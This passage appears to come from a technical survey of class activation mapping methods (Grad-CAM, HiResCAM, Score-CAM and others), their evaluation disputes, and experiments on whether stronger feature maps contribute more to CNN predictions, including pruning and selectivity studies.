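$$\alpha_{k,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j g_k(j) \qquad\qquad L_c(j) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{k,c}\,a_k(j)\Big)$$

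Computing the heat map $L_c$ takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. The final ReLU sets positions with a negative total to zero, since they probably belong to other classes. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error on an ImageNet localisation test from 59.65% to 74.98%.

At the last layer of ResNet-50, the average gradient is $w_{k,c}/N$ with $N = 49$, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM divided by 49. Software removes this constant when it rescales each heat map for display. Grad-CAM also works on networks without global average pooling. To use CAM on VGG-16, researchers had to replace its fully connected layers and retrain it, which raised its top-1 classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM required no changes to the network and located objects about as well as CAM.

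Rescaling also hides how much evidence there was for a class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM heat map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, but it also means that a bright heat map does not indicate a high score.

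Grad-CAM can use the maps of any convolutional layer, but its heat maps become less accurate at locating objects as the layer gets earlier. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to the smaller receptive fields of earlier layers, whose maps respond only to local features. Averaging the gradients probably also makes the heat maps less accurate.

### HiResCAM: a gradient for every position

If a map has two positions, with activations of 3 and 1 and gradients of +1 and −1, its average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives it a weight of 0. But the products of gradient and activation are 3 and −1, so the map's linear contribution is their sum, 2. The table shows two variations of this example.

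| Activations | Gradients | Grad-CAM weight | Grad-CAM values | Gradient times activation | Linear contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | +1 and −1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 and −1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 and −1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −3 | −2 |
| 3 and 1 | +1 and −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 and 0.4 | 3 and −0.2 | 2.8 |

In the last row, Grad-CAM treats the second position as evidence for the class, although activity there lowers the score. The gap between the two methods has an exact form:

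$$\sum_j g_k(j)\,a_k(j) = N\,\bar g_k\,F_k + N\,\text{Cov}(g_k, a_k)$$

where $\bar g_k$ is the average gradient and $F_k$ is the map's strength. Grad-CAM keeps the first term and drops the covariance, which measures whether the map is most active where its activity counts most. At the last layer with global average pooling, the gradients are all equal and the covariance is zero.

HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

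$$H_c(j) = \sum_k g_k(j)\,a_k(j)$$

It costs the same as Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin prove a guarantee for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, provided that HiResCAM uses the maps of that last convolutional layer. Each gradient is then a fixed weight for one map, one position and one class, so

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j H_c(j)$$

Before ReLU sets its negative values to zero, the heat map divides the score, excluding the bias, exactly among the positions. Draelos and Carin say that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for earlier layers or for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. They know of no gradient method that offers one for every architecture and layer.

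In practice, the guarantee covers few cases that CAM doesn't already cover. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in global average pooling, where all three methods agree, so Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling to compare the methods. They trained these variants on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object, and measured how far each heat map was from the true division of the score. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction. In the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

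Crowd workers also compared the two methods' heat maps for 250 image-class pairs, without knowing which method had made which map. For most classes, they judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger 71% of the time and HiResCAM's 14%. In the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's highlights also overlapped hand-drawn object outlines slightly better, with an average intersection over union of 31.8% against 29.1%. A heat map can therefore look better because it covers parts of the object that the network did not use.

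XGrad-CAM is a compromise between the two. It averages a map's gradients in proportion to its activations, so the first map in the table gets a weight of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. The weighted map has values of 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the correct total of 2. But a single weight multiplies every position by the same number, so 0.5 of that total goes to the position that lowers the score.

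### Removing the map or masking the picture

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, avoid gradients by setting one map at a time to zero. If $s_{c,-k}$ is the class score without map $k$, the weight is

$$\alpha_{k,c} = \frac{s_c - s_{c,-k}}{s_c}$$

and the heat map is again the weighted sum of the maps after ReLU. The network has to recompute every layer after the chosen one once per map, which means 2,048 times for ResNet-50's final maps.

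The numerator, the drop in the score, directly measures what the map adds, given all the others. For ResNet-50's final maps it equals weight times strength, $w_{k,c}F_k$. The heat map then multiplies this by the activations, so if two maps have the same class weight and one is twice as strong, the stronger one adds twice as much to the score but four times as much to the heat map's total. Dividing by $s_c$ also reverses the sign of every weight when the class score is negative. The drop in the score, without the division, is the better number for measuring a map's contribution rather than drawing a heat map.

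Removing one map at a time also misses redundancy. If either of two maps is enough to maintain the class score, removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so both get a weight of zero.

Instead of removing a map, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, use it as a mask on the picture. They enlarge the map to the size of the picture, rescale it so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, multiply the picture by it and run the network again:

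$$H_k = \frac{U_k - \min U_k}{\max U_k - \min U_k} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{k,c} = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_i e^{S_i}} \qquad\qquad S_k = s_c(x \odot H_k) - s_c(x_b)$$

Here $U_k$ is the enlarged map, $x$ is the picture and $x_b$ is a baseline picture. Each map needs a full forward pass, so ResNet-50's final maps take 2,048 passes. The baseline has no effect on the weights, because subtracting the same number from every $S_k$ leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. Because of the exponential, a mask that scores 3 points higher than another gets about 20 times the weight.

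Score-CAM measures how much an image region contributes to the class score, which can differ from how much the map contributes. Rescaling discards the map's strength, so a faint map and a strong one of the same shape produce the same mask. The weights are also never negative. Used as a mask, the cat-body map that lowers the dog score would still leave the dog's body visible, so Score-CAM can give it a large positive weight for "dog".

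Wang and colleagues argue that gradients can vanish or be noisy, and that Grad-CAM suffers from what they call false confidence. In their example, three maps had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they kept only the image region that each map highlighted, the map with the highest weight raised the target score least. This is weak evidence against the gradients, because a map with a large weight can contribute little if it is only weakly active, and because every other map can also respond to the region that was kept.

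### Sharing a score among maps that interact

Integrated gradients can also divide the score among a layer's maps instead of the pixels, with every map at zero as the baseline. In the example with maps A and B both at 3, the unit stays off until the maps reach two thirds of their full value. A's average gradient is therefore 1/3, and multiplying it by A's value of 3 gives A a share of 1.

The Shapley value averages A's contribution over the two orders in which the maps can join. If A joins first, it adds nothing, because 3 alone is below the threshold of 4. If it joins after B, it adds 2, so its Shapley value is also 1. The table shows A's contribution under each measure. Its activation is 3 in every case.

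| Activation of B | Class score | Gradient times activation | Drop when A is removed | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

The drops can add up to more than the score. In the last row, the score is 5, but removing A lowers it by 3 and removing B lowers it by 5, because each map helps the other pass the threshold. Integrated gradients and Shapley values always divide up the actual total, but by different rules. The drop measures the effect of removing A, while the other two methods assign A a share of the credit for the score. An analyst has to choose which of these to measure before comparing maps in an earlier layer.

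The next table compares the costs for ResNet-50's 2,048 final maps and one class. A partial pass covers only the layers after the maps.

| Method | Cost after the first forward pass | Result at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 partial backward pass | CAM divided by 49 |
| HiResCAM | 1 partial backward pass | CAM divided by 49 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | about 50 partial forward and backward passes | CAM divided by 49 |
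| Ablation-CAM | 2,048 partial forward passes | counts each map's strength twice |
| Score-CAM | 2,048 full forward passes | no fixed relation to CAM |

### Heat maps over regions the network cannot use

Grad-CAM applies one weight to a whole map, so it can highlight a position that the later layers ignore. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a small network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, max pooling and one fully connected layer. The fully connected layer has zero weights for the lower half of the maps, and all the other weights are random. For more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at a position is at least

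$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the maps, $h'$ and $w'$ are the same after pooling, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and $m$ is the patch of pixels under the filter. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't entirely black, including in the half that the network ignores.

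The theorem describes an average over random networks. In any one network, the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive, and the final ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM can produce a false highlight, but not that it will do so in every network.

The researchers trained a VGG-like network and kept the first fully connected layer's weights at zero for the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the final maps. The top 5 rows still depended on some pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, had no effect on the output. The network's top-1 accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

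The test used two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. The pictures in one set were made by joining slices of two ImageNet photographs, and those in the other came from an image generator. The score was the length of the heat map (the square root of the sum of its squared values) in the unseen part as a share of its length in the whole picture. An evenly spread heat map would score about 49%.

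| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM++ is a version of Grad-CAM that averages only the positive gradients and weights them by higher-order derivatives. Measuring a map's effect directly, as Ablation-CAM does, helped very little. Even if a method gets a map's total contribution right, it assigns that contribution to the wrong places if it spreads it in proportion to the map's activations.

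HiResCAM scored zero even though this network has several fully connected layers and so falls outside the guarantee. The gradient at an ignored position is zero in any network, so the product is zero too. But HiResCAM also missed pixels that affected the score. Its enlarged heat map was blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, while only 24% had no effect on the score. The other blank pixels affected it through positions higher up in the maps.

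The restriction was artificial, and an ordinary network is unlikely to ignore a fixed band of every picture. The failure can't occur at the last layer of a ResNet, where every position has the same weight. It can occur to a lesser degree in VGG-16 and in earlier layers, where the weights differ between positions. Draelos and Carin give examples of two lung findings from a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM version might have rejected a network that was using the right organ.

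### Disputes over how to score heat maps

Many comparisons rely on masking the picture with its heat map and running the network again. Average drop is the average percentage by which the class probability falls:

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

where $Y_i$ is the probability for the whole picture $i$ and $O_i$ is the probability for the masked one. Average increase is the percentage of pictures for which the probability rises. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures with VGG-16, Wang and colleagues reported an average drop of 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM.

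Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* that a meaningless heat map does better than either. Their Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top left corner, so the masked picture is almost identical to the original. They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The table also includes their score, ADCC, for which higher is better.

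| Heat map | VGG-16: drop | VGG-16: increase | VGG-16: ADCC | ResNet-50: drop | ResNet-50: increase | ResNet-50: ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 47.54 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 53.52 | 32.99 | 24.27 | 75.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 75.65 | 12.82 | 40.63 | 75.86 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 81.66 | 8.61 | 46.00 | 78.14 |

Fake-CAM's average increase is close to 50% because the measure counts any rise, however small, and a tiny change to a picture is almost as likely to raise the probability as to lower it.

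ADCC is the harmonic mean of three measures, so it is low if any of them is poor. The masked picture should produce nearly the same heat map as the original, the heat map should highlight little of the picture, and the average drop should be small. Fake-CAM scores low because it highlights everything. Score-CAM did best on VGG-16 and the three ResNets, but Grad-CAM did best on two ResNeXt networks, so the ranking depends on the architecture. ADCC also favours small highlights, even for a network that uses the whole picture, and it does not test whether the weight given to a feature map is right.

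The amount of the picture that a heat map leaves visible explains part of the disagreement between earlier studies. Desai and Ramaswamy kept the same number of pixels for every method. With the top 30% of pixels on VGG-16, the average drop was 38.85% for Ablation-CAM, 43.36% for Grad-CAM and 60.01% for Grad-CAM++, which reverses the order of the two gradient methods in the table above. In their ResNet-50 test, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM nearly tied, with drops of 31.01% and 31.70%. They left Grad-CAM++ out of that test because they considered it equivalent to Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but Poppi and colleagues found large differences there, which contradicts this. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, and its heat maps highlighted about twice as much of the picture.

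As with occlusion, part of the drop may also come from the mask itself.

Other studies check whether the heat map covers the labelled object. Draelos and Carin reject this as a test of explanations because a correct heat map may highlight the background, like the water around the duck. Results from Selvaraju and colleagues support this objection. Replacing the gradients with their absolute values discards the difference between evidence for and against a class, yet it slightly reduced the localisation error, from 59.65% to 58.19%.

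Draelos and Carin conclude that only a proof can show that a method is faithful to a network. By that standard, nearly every earlier layer lacks an acceptable method. A less demanding check is to build a network whose behaviour is known, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did, and reject methods that describe it wrongly. Another is to compare a heat map with the effect of covering patches of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for 2,510 PASCAL pictures and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, so even Grad-CAM's heat maps are only a rough guide to which patches matter.

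### Newer methods and vision transformers

Recent methods still use Grad-CAM's weights but check them by changing the maps. In CE-FAM (2025), Kuroki and Yamasaki calculate a score for a concept, such as "striped", from the strengths of maps in many layers. They rank a layer's maps by average gradient times strength and keep the top 20, for example. Then they replace the strengths of these maps one by one with the average strength in the layer and record how far the class probability falls. The area under the curve of these drops is the concept's contribution to the class, which is negative if the probability rises.

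This method works at any layer and measures a real change in the output. But the replacement value may be too high for a weak map with a large gradient. If such a map's strength is below the layer's average, replacing it makes it stronger instead of removing it. As in Grad-CAM, positive and negative gradients at different positions can also cancel in the average, so a map with strong gradients of both signs may rank too low to be selected.

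Kuroki and Yamasaki also apply CE-FAM to the vision transformer ViT-B/16 by arranging the tokens from a block's output in a grid. This makes the formulas usable, but several things change:

- Many vision transformers compute the class scores from the class token alone. After the last block, the image tokens no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give a blank heat map. An analyst has to use the output of an earlier block.
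- Attention multiplies tokens by weights that depend on the tokens themselves, and layer normalisation divides by their spread. The score is then no longer a linear function of the activations, even for small changes, so the products of gradient and activation need not add up to the score minus the bias terms.
- Activations can be negative. A negative activation with a negative gradient counts as evidence for the class, and setting a unit to zero may raise its value instead of removing a pattern.

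High-norm tokens cause a further problem for Score-CAM. Suppose a unit's lowest value is zero and its value at one background token is ten times its highest value elsewhere. Rescaling gives that token 1 and every other token at most 0.1, so the masked picture is nearly black except for one square of background. The class score for that picture is poor evidence of what the unit does in the network.

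## Experiments on whether stronger maps matter more

To test the rule that stronger maps contribute more, researchers have removed maps from trained networks and measured the damage. A map's average strength predicted the damage moderately well in networks retrained to recognise birds or flowers, but hardly at all in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates a map's contribution, predicted the damage better in all five comparisons.

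Some experiments in this field test a map's strength, while others test its contribution or its selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the others. The measure of damage also matters, because removing one map can halve a single class's accuracy while barely changing overall accuracy.

### Ranking maps by the effect of removing them

To make a network faster, engineers prune it by removing whole maps. The most direct way to choose which maps to remove is to take out each one in turn and record how much the loss changes. This is slow for a network like VGG-16, which has 4,224 maps in its convolutional layers, because each map needs its own run over the training pictures. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) ran this test and then checked how well several faster criteria reproduced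 its ranking.

The experiments used AlexNet and VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet and then on photographs of either 200 bird species or 102 kinds of flower. A fifth test used an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet. In the VGG-16 for birds, the typical map mattered less in deeper layers, but every layer had some maps that ranked among the most important in the network.

The reference ranking orders maps by how much the loss changes when each one is removed, ignoring whether the loss rises or falls. The network lost more accuracy when the researchers instead used the signed change, deleting first the maps whose removal lowered the loss most. They think large changes in both directions accumulated and made the network unstable.

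One cheap criterion is the mean activation, which is the map's strength averaged over pictures. Another, the Taylor criterion, multiplies each activation by the gradient of the loss:

$$T_k = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k(j)}\,a_k(j)\right|$$

If the loss changed linearly as the map was scaled down to zero, removing the map would change the loss by $N$ times this amount. The number of positions $N$ is the same for every map in a layer, so it doesn't affect the ranking within a layer. The criterion uses the same product of gradient and activation as HiResCAM, but takes the gradient of the loss instead of a class score.

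The researchers compute $T_k$ for each picture, taking the absolute value before they average over pictures. Near the end of training, the average gradient is close to zero, so a map's helpful and harmful effects would otherwise cancel. A map that raises the loss by 0.3 on half the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the loss on every picture.

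The table gives the rank correlation, within each layer, between each criterion and the real effect of removing a map. A value of 1 means the criterion ranks the maps in exactly the right order, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

| Network and pictures | Size of the filter's weights | Mean activation | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
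| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The mean activation column is a direct test of whether stronger maps matter more. In the four networks retrained for birds or flowers, they tended to, with many exceptions. In the ImageNet network, there was almost no such relation, and even the size of a filter's weights, which doesn't depend on any picture, predicted a map's importance far better.

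Molchanov and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a network retrained for flowers still has maps for dogs and cars, which are nearly inactive on flowers. Removing them changes little, so their low strength is a correct sign that they are unimportant. A network that still has to recognise all 1,000 ImageNet classes probably has fewer such maps, and strength is then a poor way to rank the rest.

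The advantage of activation times gradient is not very surprising, because the formula approximates the quantity that the researchers used as the reference. Even so, its correlation with that reference on ImageNet was only 0.58. The formula ignores the curvature of the loss, which matters because removing a map is a large change.

The gap between the two criteria depended on the layer. In the VGG-16 for birds, the correlations for mean activation and activation times gradient were 0.65 and 0.95 in the first layer, and 0.43 and 0.54 in the eighth. In the last convolutional layer both were 0.77, so a map's strength was as good a guide there as its estimated contribution.

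Strength is less useful for comparing maps from different layers. In the same network, the correlation for mean activation fell from 0.56 within layers to 0.35 across all layers, because typical activations differ in size from layer to layer. Dividing each map's value by the combined size of all the values in its layer raised the correlation to 0.64. The same correction raised the correlation for activation times gradient from 0.14 to 0.73.

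### What happens after retraining

Engineers normally retrain a network after pruning it, which can let the remaining maps partly compensate for the removed ones. Molchanov and colleagues retrained briefly after removing each map. When they reduced an AlexNet for classifying flowers to 41% of its maps in this way, its accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 79.8%, without any further training at the end. When they pruned AlexNet on ImageNet, choosing which maps to remove by activation times gradient gave accuracy 1% to 10% higher than choosing at random, for the same number of maps. For the same amount of computation, the difference was only 0% to 4%.

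Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested whether the loss right after pruning predicts the accuracy after retraining. They trained about 37,000 models. They made many pruned copies of each of three convolutional networks, each time removing a different random half of the filters in the layers they pruned. They recorded each copy's loss, retrained it and measured its accuracy on test pictures. Two of the networks used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

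They compared the two rankings with the Kendall coefficient, which is based on how many pairs of pruned networks both rankings put in the same order. A lower loss should go with a higher accuracy, so a useful ranking would give a value close to −1. The last column shows how many pruned networks ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss before retraining.

| Network and pictures | Kendall coefficient | More accurate than the lowest-loss choice |
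|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25.3% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71.2% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.19 | 36.9% |

None of the coefficients is negative. In VGG19, picking the network with the lowest loss was worse than picking one at random. A smaller test with ten pruned versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 gave a similar result. The network with the lower loss had the lower accuracy in 26 of 45 pairs, though ten networks are too few to show much by themselves.

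The loss was a good guide only in a tiny network for handwritten digits, which had ten filters in each layer, so the researchers could try every combination. The coefficients were between −0.60 and −0.76 when they removed two filters from one layer, −0.14 when they removed five from each of the three layers at once, and +0.24 when they removed eight from the first layer. Harder tasks and larger networks also weakened the relation.

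Feng and colleagues applied the same test to the Taylor criterion in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100. The correlation with final accuracy was 0.046 for the scores of the removed filters and −0.006 for the size of the removed weights. They describe the first result as contradicting the idea behind the Taylor criterion and the second as consistent with the method based on weight size. But neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.39 and 0.91), so the data don't favour either method.

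Two random halves of a layer probably contain a similar mix of important and unimportant maps, so the pruned networks may not have differed much to begin with. The experiment did not compare removing the strongest half with removing the weakest half.

Even if the result holds, it concerns which maps a network can do without after retraining, and these may include maps that contribute a lot to its current predictions. Explaining a prediction involves a fixed network, so the correlations from 2016 are more relevant evidence. Feng and colleagues also note that rankings based on the loss still work for pruning methods that skip retraining.

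### Class selectivity

Many studies of single units look for maps that respond mainly to one class. To measure this, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, calculate a map's average strength for each class separately. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average strength over all the other classes, the class selectivity is

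$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Selectivity ranges from 0, for a map that is equally strong for every class, to 1, for a map that responds to only one class. If a map's average strength is 6 for border collies and 2 for everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Doubling all its activations gives 8/16, which is also 0.5, so selectivity does not depend on strength. A map with an average strength of only 0.02 for one class and 0 for the rest has a selectivity of 1, the highest possible.

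Morcos and colleagues set one map or unit at a time to zero and measured the loss on test pictures. If selective maps are important, removing them should do more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective maps tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective maps was no more harmful than removing others.

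The researchers also tried replacing a map with its average activation instead of zero. This did more damage, so they used zero throughout. They acknowledge that selectivity is an imperfect measure of information, because a map that carries a little information about every class has low selectivity. They repeated the experiments with mutual information, which counts that information, and got similar results.

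From this they concluded that selective units may even harm a network, and that methods based on the pictures that activate a unit most may mislead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the measure of damage was too coarse, because a map for one kind of object should matter for the few classes in which that object appears, and an average over all classes hides this.

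Their main example is a unit that responds to beds, in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls, in the same kind of network, lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

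For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered the accuracy of at least one class by more than 10 points, while the effect on overall accuracy stayed below 1% for every unit. Part of this could be chance, because each class has only 200 validation pictures and the worst of 365 class results will usually look bad. To check, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of the layer's units instead of single units. This did less damage to the worst-affected class, so the effect is not only chance.

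Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less. But selectivity was a good predictor of how much accuracy fell for the worst-affected class. The total size of a unit's weights predicted both drops in accuracy.

Selectivity is a weaker guide to which class a unit's removal damages most. The researchers trained a simple model on the units of three AlexNets to predict that class. The model was right for 38.1% of the units in two other AlexNets when it used selectivity, and for 38.7% when it used how well each unit matched labelled concepts. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, so both measures are informative.

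The damage from removing one unit also depends on how the network was built and trained. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation makes maps less selective and networks more robust to losing several of them. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to their AlexNet, the largest drops in class accuracy shrank. Randomly switching off half the maps in the last convolutional layer during training reduced the drops much further. The bed unit comes from a network trained without either technique, so removing it may do more damage than removing a typical unit in a modern ResNet.

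Morcos and colleagues found that networks that had to memorise shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster as maps were removed at random than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, the five that did best on new pictures also lost accuracy more slowly as maps were removed than the five that did worst.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

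Removing a map shows what happens to a network that has already learned to use it, and it can miss information that several maps share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\log p_{\text{correct}} - \alpha\,\bar S$$

where $\bar S$ is the average selectivity of the maps in all convolutional layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They left the output layer out, because its units have to prefer one class each.

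The table shows results for a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Setting of $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |
| 5 | not stated | about 25% |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy by about 2 points, and reducing it by two thirds did not lower accuracy. Accuracy fell when average selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting. Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in every network. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, dividing the average selectivity by 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and dividing it by about 20 lowered accuracy by 2 points. In a VGG16, dividing it by 5 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points.

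A network could avoid the penalty by spreading selectivity over several maps, so that no single map is selective but a weighted sum of them is. To test for this, the researchers searched each network for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity. That selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network.

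A network can recognise classes without selective maps because class scores depend on the difference in a map's strength between classes, whereas selectivity depends on the ratio. Suppose one map has an average strength of 0.2 for dogs and 0 for cats, and another has 6 for dogs and 4 for cats. Their selectivities are 1 and 0.2. If both have a weight of 1 for the dog class, the first map adds an average of 0.2 more to the dog score for dogs than for cats, and the second adds 2.0 more. The stronger map is therefore ten times as useful for separating the two classes, even though it is less selective.

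This experiment does not test map strength. It also doesn't contradict the result for the bed unit, because the AlexNet may still depend on its dedicated bed map even though a network can work without one. Leavitt and Morcos caution that their results cover only convolutional networks trained on standard image datasets.

### How few maps one class depends on

Bau and colleagues removed units in groups to find out how many a class needs. They used the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 place classifier. For each class, they removed each unit separately and ranked the units by how much removal reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from all the others. Both answers were equally likely in this test, so guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the effects of removing groups on validation pictures, so chance results in the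 ranking could not carry over to the measured effects.

For "ski resort", the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | "Ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not stated |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

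The other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class, about 4% of the layer, reduced the network's accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, which is close to guessing. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 lowered accuracy on the class by an average of 3.6 points. The other units are still useful, since without them the network can hardly classify any other class.

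In 2018, Zhou and colleagues found a similar result in AlexNet. They removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered the accuracy of the class by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

Both experiments rank units by the damage from removing them, so they measure contribution. Neither compares these units with the strongest ones, so it is unclear whether the 20 strongest units would have done as well. Bau and colleagues do report that the important units were mostly more active on pictures of the classes they supported. This fits the version of the rule that compares one map with itself across pictures, but it is weaker support for ranking different maps by strength.

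### Comparing activations with contributions

Melander and colleagues directly compared the strength of feature maps with their contribution to the classification score in ResNet-50, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They calculated each map's contribution for each image by applying integrated gradients with ten steps and summing the results over all positions in the map.

To measure how unevenly a quantity is spread over maps, they used the Hoyer index. For $n$ maps with values $x_1$ to $x_n$, it is

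$$H = \frac{\sqrt n - \sum_i |x_i| \,\big/ \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt n - 1}$$

The index is 0 when all the values are the same size and 1 when only one map has a value other than zero. Suppose four final maps have these invented strengths and weights for one class:

| Map | Strength | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| C | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
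| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Hoyer index is 0.17 for the strengths and 0.77 for the contributions. The strengths are fairly even, but nearly all of the score comes from map C, which is only the third strongest, and map B lowers the score.

In ResNet-50, the index was higher for contributions than for activations in every block examined, and the contributions became more concentrated with depth. Some of this is expected, since multiplying fairly even strengths by very uneven weights usually gives uneven products. The result is still useful because it shows how much of a network's activity has little effect on the prediction. In earlier blocks, a map that raised the score strongly at some positions usually lowered it strongly at others, so even a very active map could have a small net effect. In later blocks, a map's positive and negative effects were less closely related, and maps tended to push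 the score mainly in one direction.

The researchers then tested whether contributions are better than activations for choosing which maps to remove. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each picture's list of contributions from a limited set of recurring patterns. Each pattern is a group of maps that tend to contribute together. They did the same with activations. For each class, they took the pattern whose presence best matched pictures of that class, removed the maps with the largest weights in it, and measured accuracy.

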